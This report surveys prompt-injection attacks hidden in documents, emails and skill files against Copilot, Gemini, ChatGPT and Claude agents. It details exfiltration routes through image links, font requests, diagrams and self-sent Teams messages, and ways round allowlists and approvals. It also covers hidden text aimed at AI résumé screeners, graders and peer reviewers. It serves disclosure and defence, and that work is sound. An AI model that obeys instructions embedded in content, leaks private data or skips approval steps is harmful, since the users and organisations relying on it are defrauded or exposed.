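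The second attack used hidden instructions in emails to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. Måløy showed that these instructions could change appointment times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. Microsoft catalogued this vulnerability as CVE-2026-55145.

Microsoft fixed the memory problem for all customers without requiring them to do anything. The Outlook fix works only if an organisation turns on a setting in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, that flags messages from external senders. According to Måløy, the Word attack still worked when he published it.

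All three attacks use outside text that Copilot treats as instructions. A planted memory stays with one user, but the Word attack leaves its instructions in a file that can be passed on to other people.

### From the first report to publication

Måløy sent the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities, the exact prompts he had used, along with videos and steps for reproducing the attack. His post gives this timeline for 2026:

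| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack. |
| 9 March | Microsoft opened a case. |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on a fix. |
| 3 April | Microsoft released its first fix, a new version of Edit with Copilot. |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but reproduced the attack with a new task, changing financial figures. |
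| 10 April | Microsoft opened a second case. |
| 8 June | At Microsoft's request, Måløy moved publication to 15 July. |
| 14 July | Microsoft released its second fix, an upgrade of Copilot's model to GPT-5.5. |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6. |
| 28 July | Måløy published his post. |

Måløy and Microsoft started with a 90-day period before disclosure and extended it twice, to 144 days. According to Telepolis, Måløy offered Microsoft about two more weeks after he broke the second fix.

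The April fix stopped one wording of the attack, and Måløy got around it by giving Copilot a different task. This weakness is common in defences against prompt injection, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways and a defence that blocks one may miss the others.

Microsoft's July fix relied on a better model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, changing the model hadn't affected which planted facts got through, but a newer model could still help against hidden instructions by refusing to follow them. Måløy's test the next day shows that GPT-5.6 followed them at least once, but not whether the newer models follow them less often than the old one did.

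Måløy described how the attack works but withheld the wording of his prompt. He argues that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about, and that keeping quiet would not have made them safer. Without the prompt, outsiders can't repeat his exact test. The evidence that the attack worked in July therefore comes from Måløy, although he says Microsoft confirmed the behaviour he had reported in March.

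### Whether the attack still works

Måløy writes that he reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's current fixes in place, and that no robust fix exists for "the broader vulnerability class". TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* also describes the attack as still working after Microsoft tried several times to stop it. Telepolis reported that another fix was in preparation.

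Most press coverage dates from the days after the disclosure, and Microsoft can change Copilot without announcing it, so the July tests don't establish whether the attack still works in October 2026. A company could put a harmless sentence in white text in a source document to check whether Copilot still reads such text, but this wouldn't show whether Copilot follows hidden instructions.

### What customers can do

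Måløy says that customers cannot fully solve the problem themselves, but he suggests treating outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, checking any attached document before starting, and reviewing what Copilot writes before reusing or sharing it. Microsoft likewise advises customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review AI-generated text.

Each precaution misses part of the chain. Distrusting outside documents helps only at the start, because the instructions are next carried by a colleague's internal report. IlSoftware.it points out that a recent internal report looks more reliable than an outside attachment. Checking attachments doesn't help if Copilot finds the file in OneDrive, and reading the page won't reveal white text. Selecting the whole document would, but few people do this routinely.

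Reviewing the draft is the most useful precaution because it can catch the halved figures. It works only if the reviewer compares them with a reliable source, since 4 million looks as plausible as 8 million. A reviewer who corrects every figure can still miss the copied instructions and send out the report with the hidden text in it.

Måløy also proposes that Copilot record in each document which sources it used and what it changed. According to Telepolis, this would help people trace an attack but wouldn't prevent one. If a company found a malicious market analysis, it could look up every report Copilot had drafted from it, then every report drafted from those. Without the record, it would have to search all its Word files for the hidden text, and that search wouldn't find false figures someone had copied into a file by hand.

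### Is it a worm?

Commentators disagree about how closely the attack resembles a computer worm. Willison (2026) writes of "full self-replicating worms" in *AI Worming through Word*, while CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* uses the more cautious term "worm-like". The attack shares one essential feature with worms, as each copy can produce more copies without the original.

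It lacks another. A computer worm normally spreads from machine to machine by itself. As IlSoftware.it notes, the Word file can't send itself, open a network connection or run code. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) makes a similar point, that the attack spreads without macros or traditional malware. Instead it depends on people:

1. Someone asks Copilot to draft or edit a document.
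2. Copilot uses a file with the hidden instructions, because the user attached it or because Copilot found it in OneDrive.
3. The user keeps the result and makes it available to others.
4. Someone asks Copilot for another document, and Copilot uses that result as a source.

The attack depends on users to spread, so it resembles the Word macro viruses of the 1990s more than a worm. The Concept virus of 1995, for example, copied its code into other Word documents as people opened and saved them. Macro viruses spread widely anyway because people shared documents all the time, so an attack that depends on users can still do harm.

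How far the Word attack could spread depends on how many Copilot drafts use each infected file as a source and what share of those drafts end up with a copy of the instructions. Multiplying the two gives the average number of new infected files that each one produces. If the copying worked in a quarter of drafts, a monthly report used as a source for twelve later drafts would infect three of them on average, and the number of infected files would grow. A memo reused once would have a one-in-four chance of passing on the instructions, so the chain would usually die out.

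A proof of concept doesn't measure either number. The copying could also fail for reasons unrelated to security, for instance if Copilot shortened or reworded the instructions and the altered copy didn't work. Reports of the attack describe Måløy's tests but no spread outside them.

Måløy cites an earlier example, Morris II, a 2024 research project on email assistants that use language models, named after the Morris worm of 1988. In Morris II, a prompt in an email made the assistant repeat it in its own output, so a reply could carry it to the next person's assistant. If an assistant sends replies automatically, the prompt can spread without anyone approving each message, which is closer to how an ordinary worm works. With Copilot in Word, someone has to share the file and someone has to reuse it.

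Måløy's attack is more significant in another way because he used a commercial product that many companies already have, while the Morris II researchers worked with test email assistants. To his knowledge, his is among the first public demonstrations of instructions that copy themselves from document to document through ordinary work in a mainstream office suite.

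## Other demonstrations against Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

Måløy's instructions changed reports and copied themselves between files, but they sent nothing back to the attacker. Other researchers have used instructions in documents and emails to steal messages, passwords and files. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that make such theft possible: the assistant can read private data, reads content from outsiders, and has some way to send information out.

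Microsoft 365 Copilot meets the first two conditions by default, because it searches the user's emails, chats and shared documents, many of which other people wrote. Rehberger argues that vendors can realistically limit only what the assistant sends out, since prompt injection has no complete fix. The harm also depends on whether the assistant must ask a person before it acts.

### False answers from Gemini in Slides and Drive

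An assistant can cause harm even if it cannot send data out. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) of the security company HiddenLayer describe tests of Gemini's side panels in Google's office applications. They put instructions in the speaker notes of every slide in a Google Slides presentation. As soon as someone opened the presentation, Gemini summarised it with a five-line poem built around a line from a 1980s pop song. The test shows that Gemini read speaker notes for its summaries in September 2024.

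The researchers then found that instructions in one Google Drive file could change Gemini's answer about another. When they asked for a summary of a harmless document about bananas, Gemini instead followed instructions in a second document stored next to it. The attack also worked when another user had shared the second document, once the researchers gave it a title about bananas. Gemini in Drive searches for files that match the question, so an attacker can choose a title on a topic the victim is likely to ask about.

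These outputs were jokes, but a test in Gmail was closer to real fraud. White text in an email made Gemini display a warning that the user's password was compromised and direct them to a lookalike Google address. Gemini sent no data, but a user who trusted the warning could have typed a password into the attacker's page.

Google closed the reports as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* also reported that it planned no fixes. But in July 2025, after researchers reported a similar attack through Gmail, Google said it was adding several layers of defence, according to TechSpot. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, checks on web addresses and training that makes the model better at ignoring embedded commands among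 these defences. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A Google help page says Gemini may warn the user about malicious content or leave it out of an answer.

Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures, and neither he nor the help page mentions speaker notes. It is therefore unclear whether the 2024 Slides attack would still work.

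### Copilot attacks that needed a click

Rehberger showed in 2024 that a Word document in OneDrive could make Copilot pose as a fake security product. That attack, which he recalls in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, changed only the conversation. In the same post he describes a longer attack that stole data. His demonstration used an email and worked like this:

1. The user asked Copilot about the email.
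2. Copilot followed the instructions in it and searched the mailbox for another message, such as one with a login code. It didn't ask the user first.
3. Copilot wrote an ordinary-looking link and added the stolen text to the link's address. The text was in Unicode tag characters, which correspond to ordinary letters but don't appear on the screen.
4. The user clicked the link, and the browser sent the full address, including the stolen text, to the attacker's server.

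Rehberger demonstrates the injection only with an email. He names shared documents as another carrier, and the sample instructions in his appendix are written for a document.

In January 2024 Rehberger reported the invisible characters on their own, and Microsoft closed the report as low severity a day later. It opened a case in February, after he demonstrated the complete theft. By July his attack had stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain its fix, but he noticed that Copilot no longer displayed links.

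Bargury demonstrated other attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Willison describes one in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that also began with an email. When the user asked for a summary, hidden text in the email made Copilot check the company's files to see whether its earnings exceeded a certain amount. Copilot then offered one of two links depending on the answer, so the attacker could learn it by seeing which link the user clicked. Neither address contained company data, so a filter that looked for stolen text in outgoing links would have found nothing.

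A year later, Bargury's team reported in the newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise* that its 2024 attacks still worked on Copilot and that similar ones worked on Gemini. In one Gemini demonstration, a user asked for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's instead. This kind of fraud works even if the assistant has no outside connection, because the user makes the payment. The newsletter lists both the Gemini report and the Copilot attacks as closed after more than 90 days.

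BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes how another researcher, Adam Logue, hid white text in an Excel file. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot collected recent emails and put their contents behind a fake login button drawn with Mermaid, a tool for making diagrams from text. Clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this by making such diagrams non-interactive, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot arbitrary data exfiltration via Mermaid diagrams*.

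### A greeting in a Word document

Some attacks on Copilot needed no click. EchoLeak, which Aim Security discovered, began with an email. Rehberger's later attack used a shared Word document. The victim opened it in Word and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then followed the instructions in the document, searched the victim's mailbox for a particular email, and sent that email's contents to Rehberger's server.

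The attack sent out the email's text through a feature that displays web pages inside the Copilot chat. Copilot removed ordinary images from these pages, because a browser requests each image from a server and the address of the request can carry data. But the pages could still load fonts from a server. The instructions had Copilot build a page that used a font from Rehberger's server, with the email's text in the font's address. When the page appeared, the browser requested the font and sent the text to that server.

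Copilot showed the page's code by default, and the user had to switch to the preview to see the page. Rehberger added a request to open the preview, and Copilot did so.

Browsers can block such requests if a website lists the servers from which its pages may load content. Copilot runs inside many Microsoft products, and Rehberger found that each had a different list, so Copilot's security depended partly on which application it ran in. The rules for fonts were often looser than those for images. The same attack worked in Word for the desktop, Word for the web and Excel.

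Rehberger first reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft resolved it on 5 March 2026 as CVE-2026-24299. Fixing the font route removes one way to send the result out, but it doesn't stop Copilot from following instructions in a document.

### A planted memory

A second attack from Rehberger's talk stole information that the user typed later. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and asked Copilot for a summary, which looked normal and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a memory, as in Måløy's first attack. From then on, whenever the user gave Copilot a password or code, Copilot sent it to the attacker through the font route.

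Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. The instruction stays inactive in the conversation until the user's next message triggers it, and this delay gets past some safeguards. For example, a check for whether the user had just sent a message would pass, even though the user was only answering a question about Einstein.

The user could have noticed a small "Memory updated" line below the reply. The company's administrators had less evidence because, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory didn't appear in its audit logs. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed on 6 December 2025. Rehberger suspects the fix relied on a more resistant model and on blocking suspicious content, so new wording might still get through.

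He also found that a file uploaded to the consumer version of Copilot could plant entries in its memory. In the Edge browser, instructions in a file made Copilot open a web address containing everything it remembered about the user. When he tried the Edge attack again in 2026, Copilot blocked the file each time.

### Images and trusted servers in ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT's connectors let it search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Bargury's shared policy document used the 300-word instruction in white one-point type to exploit the Drive connector. According to Schneier on Security, the victim in his video asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting. ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Drive for API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services, and sends them to the attacker.

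The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that the file was a Google Doc and only had to be in the victim's Drive. An attacker could put it there by sharing it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, from Bargury's company, also shows a version in which the victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

The attack used an image link to send the keys to the attacker. If ChatGPT's answer contains an image link, the user's browser requests the image immediately, and the attacker can have the keys added to the address. To prevent this, OpenAI had made ChatGPT check each image address before loading it. The check rejected the researchers' own server but accepted Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft service where customers can store files. The researchers put an ordinary picture there and turned on logging, so Azure recorded each request for the picture,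 including the victim's keys.

OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111, and *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the flaw as fixed because the original injection no longer works. Blocking one injection may not stop others, though. After Microsoft blocked Måløy's first wording, he succeeded with another.

A similar attack worked on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. Noma Labs, a security company's research team, called it GeminiJack. An attacker put instructions in a shared Google Doc, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee later ran a routine search that brought up the attacker's text, Gemini also searched for whatever the attacker wanted and put the results in an image address. The employee didn't have to open the attacker's document.

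Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025 and worked with Google on a fix, which was complete by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. In its own post, Noma says the fix addressed the confusion between instructions and content in Gemini's search system. Google hasn't published the technical details, so outsiders can't judge how far the fix goes.

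### A Word file in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with files in folders the user selects. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that by default it can reach only a short list of internet addresses, which should make file theft harder. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that a Word file could be used to get around this limit.

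In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a .docx found online that appears to be a Claude skill. Skills are normally plain text files, but this one looks as if someone had edited it in Word. It contains a hidden instruction in white one-point type, with the line spacing cut to a tenth so it takes up almost no height.

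The victim asks Cowork to analyse the property files using the skill. Claude extracts the text from the .docx, finds the hidden instruction, and runs a command that uploads the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's servers are on Cowork's list of permitted addresses, and the hidden instruction includes the key to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, the stolen file was a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, and Cowork didn't ask the victim to approve anything.

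As with Azure in the ChatGPT attack, the safeguard approved a service without checking whose account would receive the data.

The disguise may have made Claude more likely to obey, because the user had asked it to follow the instructions in the file. PromptArmor writes that an ordinary document could also carry the attack, but it didn't compare the two in its main demonstration, which used Claude Haiku. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records after a user developing an AI tool gave it a malicious integration guide.

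Rehberger had already reported the upload route to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic acknowledged it but hadn't fixed it when Cowork came out, according to PromptArmor. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that, after the January report, Anthropic said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated computer where it runs commands, to change how it interacts with the vulnerable service. Apostol's article predates the update, so it can't show whether the change closed the route.

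### Messages to oneself in Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's similarly named agent, Copilot Cowork, runs in Microsoft's cloud, uses mainly Claude models and can act on almost anything the user can open in Microsoft 365. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a theft that began with a skill file rather than a Word document. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious.

The victim asked for a review of the week's work, and Copilot Cowork loaded the skill. It collected links that let anyone download the victim's recent files. It then sent the victim a summary in Teams, Microsoft's chat application, with images whose addresses contained those links. When the victim opened Teams, it requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

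According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that the agent skipped this step when the recipient was the user. Images in these messages still contact an outside server, even though nobody else receives the messages.

The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor also ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 selected instead of automatic model selection. Opus 4.7 leaked more files because it searched for recent documents more thoroughly. A more capable model can therefore make a successful injection more damaging.

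PromptArmor published the attack in May 2026, describing it as a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug. Its report mentions no fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor separately disclosed to Microsoft a flaw that let data leave the agent's isolated environment directly.

A Word or PowerPoint file might start the same attack chain. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists hidden text, speaker notes, comments and metadata in Office files among the material the agent may process, but PromptArmor didn't test them in its attack.

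### What the user had to do

The table compares what started each theft and what the user did before the data left:

| Attack | Carrier | User's request | Further step by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Rehberger, 2024 | email | a question about the email | clicked a link |
| Copilot, Bargury, 2024 | email | a summary | clicked a link |
| Copilot, Logue, 2025 | Excel file | a summary | clicked a fake login button |
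| ChatGPT connectors, 2025 | Google Doc | a summary | none |
| Gemini Enterprise, 2025 | Google Doc, email or invitation | a routine search | none |
| Copilot in Word, 2026 | Word file | a greeting | none |
| Copilot memory, fixed in 2025 | uploaded document | a summary | answered a question, later typed a password |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Word file | an analysis of files | none |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | skill file | a review of the week | opened Teams |

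Only two of these thefts definitely began with a Word file, and none began with a PowerPoint file. The carrier may matter less than it seems, because the later steps depend on what the assistant can access and send. But different software passes emails and Word files to the model, so an instruction that works in an email may not work in a .docx.

In the first three rows, the user agreed to open a summary or log in, and nothing on the screen showed that the click would send private emails, so the clicks aren't approvals in any useful sense. An approval request works better if it shows exactly what the assistant is about to send and to whom.

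None of the assistants asked before searching the user's private data. Asking every time would be impractical, since people use Copilot to search their mail and files. Asking when data is about to leave makes more sense, but the vendor then has to recognise every way it can leave, including ones that don't look like sending data to a stranger, such as a font request or a message to oneself.

Users can also turn off Copilot Cowork's approvals for actions such as sending email by choosing "Don't ask again", an option PromptArmor advises companies to forbid. The agent can run tasks on a schedule, so a weekly review could leak files every week with nobody watching.

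### Claude inside Word and PowerPoint

Anthropic also offers Claude as a panel inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Office Add-ins* examines the data these panels send, without attempting an injection. The researchers opened a Word document containing five marker strings and asked Claude to multiply 47 by 23. The request to Anthropic's servers contained all five strings, because the Word panel sends the document's whole text with every prompt. In Excel and PowerPoint, the first request contained only details such as sheet names and slide numbers, and Claude fetched the content as needed.

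If the text sent from Word includes hidden runs or white text, any instructions in them would reach Claude regardless of what the user asked. Pluto Security didn't test this.

The panels also have access to any connectors the user has set up for Claude, such as Gmail, Slack or Google Calendar. In Excel and PowerPoint, Anthropic instructs the model that it can't send messages or contact outside services, but the connectors remain available and the model can disregard the instruction. Claude in PowerPoint first declined to create a calendar invitation, but created one after the researchers mentioned the calendar connector. Anthropic told them that the products work as designed and that the instruction about limits is product guidance, not a security control.

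Anthropic's *Use Claude in PowerPoint* warns users about the risk and tells them to use the product only with trusted files. It counts downloaded templates, vendor files and collaborative documents as untrusted. A salesperson adapting a customer's slides or a consultant starting from a client's template would have to do the work without Claude or ignore the warning.

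## Hidden text aimed at automated judges: résumés, coursework and manuscripts

As Barach points out in *ResumeShield* (2026), an AI résumé screener reads material supplied by the person it is evaluating. If the screener also reads text that the employer can't see, the applicant can use that text to make a separate case to the screener. Students can do the same with essays that an AI grades, and researchers with manuscripts that an AI reviews.

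### From keyword search to written assessments

Large employers usually collect applications in an *applicant tracking system*, which parses each résumé into fields such as education, employers and skills. Recruiters then search, filter or rank candidates by the words in those fields. Some applicants, worried that a missing word would exclude them, began pasting lists of skills or the whole job advert into their résumés in white type. A parser that ignores colour copies these words into the candidate's profile along with the visible text.

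If a warehouse searches résumés for "forklift licence", an applicant without one can add those words in white at the bottom of a résumé so that the search returns it. The hidden words can move the application up a list, but the trick often fails when a recruiter reads the application before deciding. The parsed profile shows the words in ordinary type with nothing in the work history to support them, and the original résumé has no visible mention of a licence.

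A language model can read the résumé for the recruiter. From the same parsed text, it may write that the candidate holds a forklift licence and meets the requirements, and add a score. The recruiter then reads this assessment, which doesn't show that the licence claim came from white text. The applicant can also hide an instruction to recommend them, which a language model may follow but a keyword search would treat as more text. Search Engine Journal compares this with web search, noting that hidden keywords affected how high Google ranked a page, while hidden instructions can affect what a language model concludes about its author.

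News media reported in 2023 that people were adding white text to their CVs to influence classifiers based on language models (Murray, *PhantomLint*, 2025). In March of that year, the researcher Mark Riedl put white text on his own web page that caused Microsoft's Bing chatbot to falsely describe him as an expert on time travel (Schneier on Security, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, 2025).

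### A count of 196,682 résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, made with the recruitment software company hireEZ. It covers 83,277 résumés from a product that matches candidates to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025, and 113,405 from several employers' applicant tracking systems, dated July 2019 to December 2025. The résumés were PDFs, not Word files.

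The program first looked for text smaller than four points, close in colour to its background, or almost without visible ink. GPT-5 then read each suspicious passage and decided whether someone had hidden it to manipulate the screening. The program flagged 2,030 résumés across the two samples, 1.19% of the first and 0.91% of the second.

The researchers checked some of the results by hand and estimated that 86% of the flagged résumés were genuine cases. The false alarms included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that neither this program nor a second detector had flagged, and found no hidden text. They call the 1% rate a lower bound because the program may miss cases. Removing the false alarms would lower it to about 0.9%, but with a sample of only 100, the program could still be missing hidden text in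 up to about 3% of résumés. The true rate could therefore be slightly lower than 1% or several times higher.

Most of the hidden text contained no instructions. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first sample and 95.7% in the second, it was only professional content. This was most often a list of skills, but some résumés hid job requirements copied from an advert, work experience or qualifications. By these percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Most of those instructions combined several known techniques, and none used the odd strings of characters that researchers generate by computer to steer a particular model.

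Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden keywords are more common than hidden instructions because they are more reliable. Screening software often parses a résumé into fields before comparing candidates. An instruction may be lost at that stage, but a hidden skill goes into the skills field. Keywords also work on older software. The researchers found hidden skills and experience in résumés from 2019, before screening with language models became common.

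The rate in the longer sample stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. A Duke University article, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the rate in the first sample fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true if the total number of résumés in the system grew about tenfold.

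The study can't show how many applicants lied, because the researchers didn't check whether the hidden skills were real. Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers and formerly hireEZ's chief AI scientist, told Kingery that they may have used templates that already contained it.

The researchers did not measure whether hidden text affected scores. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the team avoided testing attacks on live systems because this could harm applicants. Chen said that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. The count comes from a single company's platform, and hireEZ now uses the researchers' detectors in its products.

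### Effects on rankings

Smaller experiments with artificial hiring tasks test how hidden text affects a model that receives it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a résumé, either general praise of the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate first. In one test, all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in another, five had five years and five had ten.

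| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained among equals | Average places gained by a less experienced candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Among ten equal candidates, the average position is 5.5, so moving up about four places puts a candidate close to the top. If the model ranked everyone by experience, the less experienced candidates would average eighth place. With the instruction, DeepSeek moved such a candidate up 6.5 places on average, which would put them ahead of most people with twice their experience.

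The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek, it almost disappeared once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence, because those résumés were competing for the same top places. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the instruction.

Baxi and colleagues gave the models plain text, so their results measure how the models respond to the sentence, not whether it would still be there after text is extracted from a file. They also used only one job, one résumé template and two models that are no longer the newest.

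Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used more realistic material. They paired 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with suitable job adverts and had models classify each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They added hidden instructions, invisible keywords, invented experience or manipulated job requirements at four places in the profile. Some types of attack raised the candidate's classification in more than 80% of cases. The researchers hid the text with web markup, so these results aren't evidence about Word either.

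The success rates in these experiments depend on what the researchers count as success. Baxi and colleagues count any rise in rank, even a move from ninth to eighth place, though an employer would probably not interview a candidate in either position. Mu and colleagues require a move to a higher class. In Barach's benchmark, an attack succeeds only if it changes the screening outcome, which is closest to what an applicant cares about.

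Parsing a résumé into fields offers less protection if a language model does the parsing. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy (2025), of the job site Indeed, study attacks on models that extract candidates' qualifications and include examples from real résumés. If hidden text makes such a model overstate a skill, the error goes into the candidate's profile, where a later keyword search cannot detect it.

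### Coursework and AI graders

Students can hide text in essays as applicants can in résumés, and many submit Word files. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sîli, Küppers and Schnitzler (2025), presented at the Benelux artificial intelligence conference BNAIC, that tested four ways of injecting text into AI grading through Word files. They count it among the studies showing that hidden Word text can survive extraction and affect the task that follows.

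The study's title, *Universal Prompt Injection Techniques for Detecting LLM-Based Assignment Fraud*, points to another use. A teacher can hide text in an assignment so that a chatbot leaves a recognisable trace in its answer, which gives the teacher evidence of cheating. The student uses the same method to seek a better grade.

Other research on grading is not specific to Word. In *Prompting Science Report 5* (2026), Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues found that the risk depended on the model and the design of the injection. Even the models that resisted almost never reported detecting an attempt. A teacher who uses such a model would receive a normal grade and no warning, so the student could try again with different wording.

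*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found in an experiment that a strongly worded command could override a simple grading prompt that had no protection. The researchers expect that a person involved in the grading would probably catch such injections. This is more likely when the command is visible, because a teacher reading the essay on screen sees nothing unusual if a student has hidden it in white type, and has to notice that the grade is too high for the writing.

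### Manuscripts and AI reviewers

In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv turned out to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers, as Lin describes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026). According to Schneier on Security, the instructions were one to three sentences long, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions asked for a positive review, and some specified what to praise. The authors hid them in white text or extremely small type. Murray adds that the organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, found similar instructions in papers that had already been accepted.

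Computer scientists usually write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and share them as PDFs, but many medical researchers use Word. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested a Word manuscript in simulated medical peer review in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. According to Liu and colleagues, text in a white font changed the recommendations of chatbots used through the web. This is close to what happens when a reviewer uploads a manuscript and asks for an opinion. It is direct evidence that white text in a Word file can change a model's judgment as well as a fact in its summary. The test used one method of hiding text, so it doesn't show whether text in comments or off-page boxes would have the same effect.

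*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a larger simulation in medicine, used a urology paper and three altered versions, each with a flaw in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed them under neutral and strict prompts, with 30 runs for each condition. According to *Invisible Text Injection*, apparently a preprint of the same study, hidden text raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100% and made the models worse at finding the flaws. All three models were small and inexpensive, and vendors have since released much stronger ones.

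*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that white text in PDFs produced acceptance rates of up to 100%. The models also tended to accept papers with no hidden text, so the high rate alone doesn't show how much the trick helped, and an author in that setting may gain little from it. Hidden praise can also backfire, because a model that recognises it may lower the score.

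### What carries over between PDF and Word

Converting a Word file to PDF normally removes hidden-font text but keeps white and tiny text. The PDF experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about the effects of white text that starts in Word, although Word files and PDFs may go through different text extractors.

A journal that gives reviewers only PDFs incidentally blocks text hidden with Word's hidden-text setting, but an applicant tracking system that parses the original .docx can still extract it.

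The 1% rate from Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply to Word résumés. Exporting a résumé from Word to PDF removes any hidden-font text, so the study would miss applicants who tried that method. Manipulation would also be harder to recognise in Word files, which often contain hidden text for innocent reasons. A company that counted every Word résumé with hidden text as an attempt to cheat could easily get a figure above 1% that included many innocent applicants.

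### Self-defence, deception and traps

Applicants can defend white text as a response to a system they can't see. Employers rarely explain how their software ranks people, and the software may put an application at the bottom of the list before anyone has read it. This defense is strongest when the hidden words are true, as when an applicant who knows Python adds the word in white so that the software registers the skill. But the applicant could also list the skill in visible type, where the recruiter could ask about it. The defense doesn't justify hiding a false qualification or an instruction to recommend the candidate.

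Hidden text also fails as a general defence for applicants. In experiments by Baxi and colleagues, it helped most when few candidates used it, and those gains came at the expense of candidates who didn't. Almost nobody benefited once nearly everyone used it.

Employers' advisers treat the practice as manipulation. The American law firm Mintz (2026) recommends that employers train staff to recognise it, ask vendors how they detect hidden text, regularly test their screening tools for manipulated or biased results, and keep records. A strict policy can harm honest applicants, however. If an employer rejected every résumé flagged by the program that Zhang and colleagues used, about one in seven rejections would be a mistake, and some of the others would affect people who had unknowingly downloaded a template that contained hidden text.

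Researchers make a similar case for self-defence. An author interviewed by the Blog of the APA (2025) began hiding prompts in papers after a rejection, which the author believed was due to a review written entirely by a language model. Two other reviewers had leaned towards accepting the paper, and the editors didn't assign a replacement reviewer. Among the 18 manuscripts, one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Lin considers the practice research misconduct. An instruction that makes a chatbot insert an unusual phrase could serve as a test, because it reveals that the reviewer used one without making the review more favourable, whereas a request for praise benefits the author whether or not anyone discovers it.

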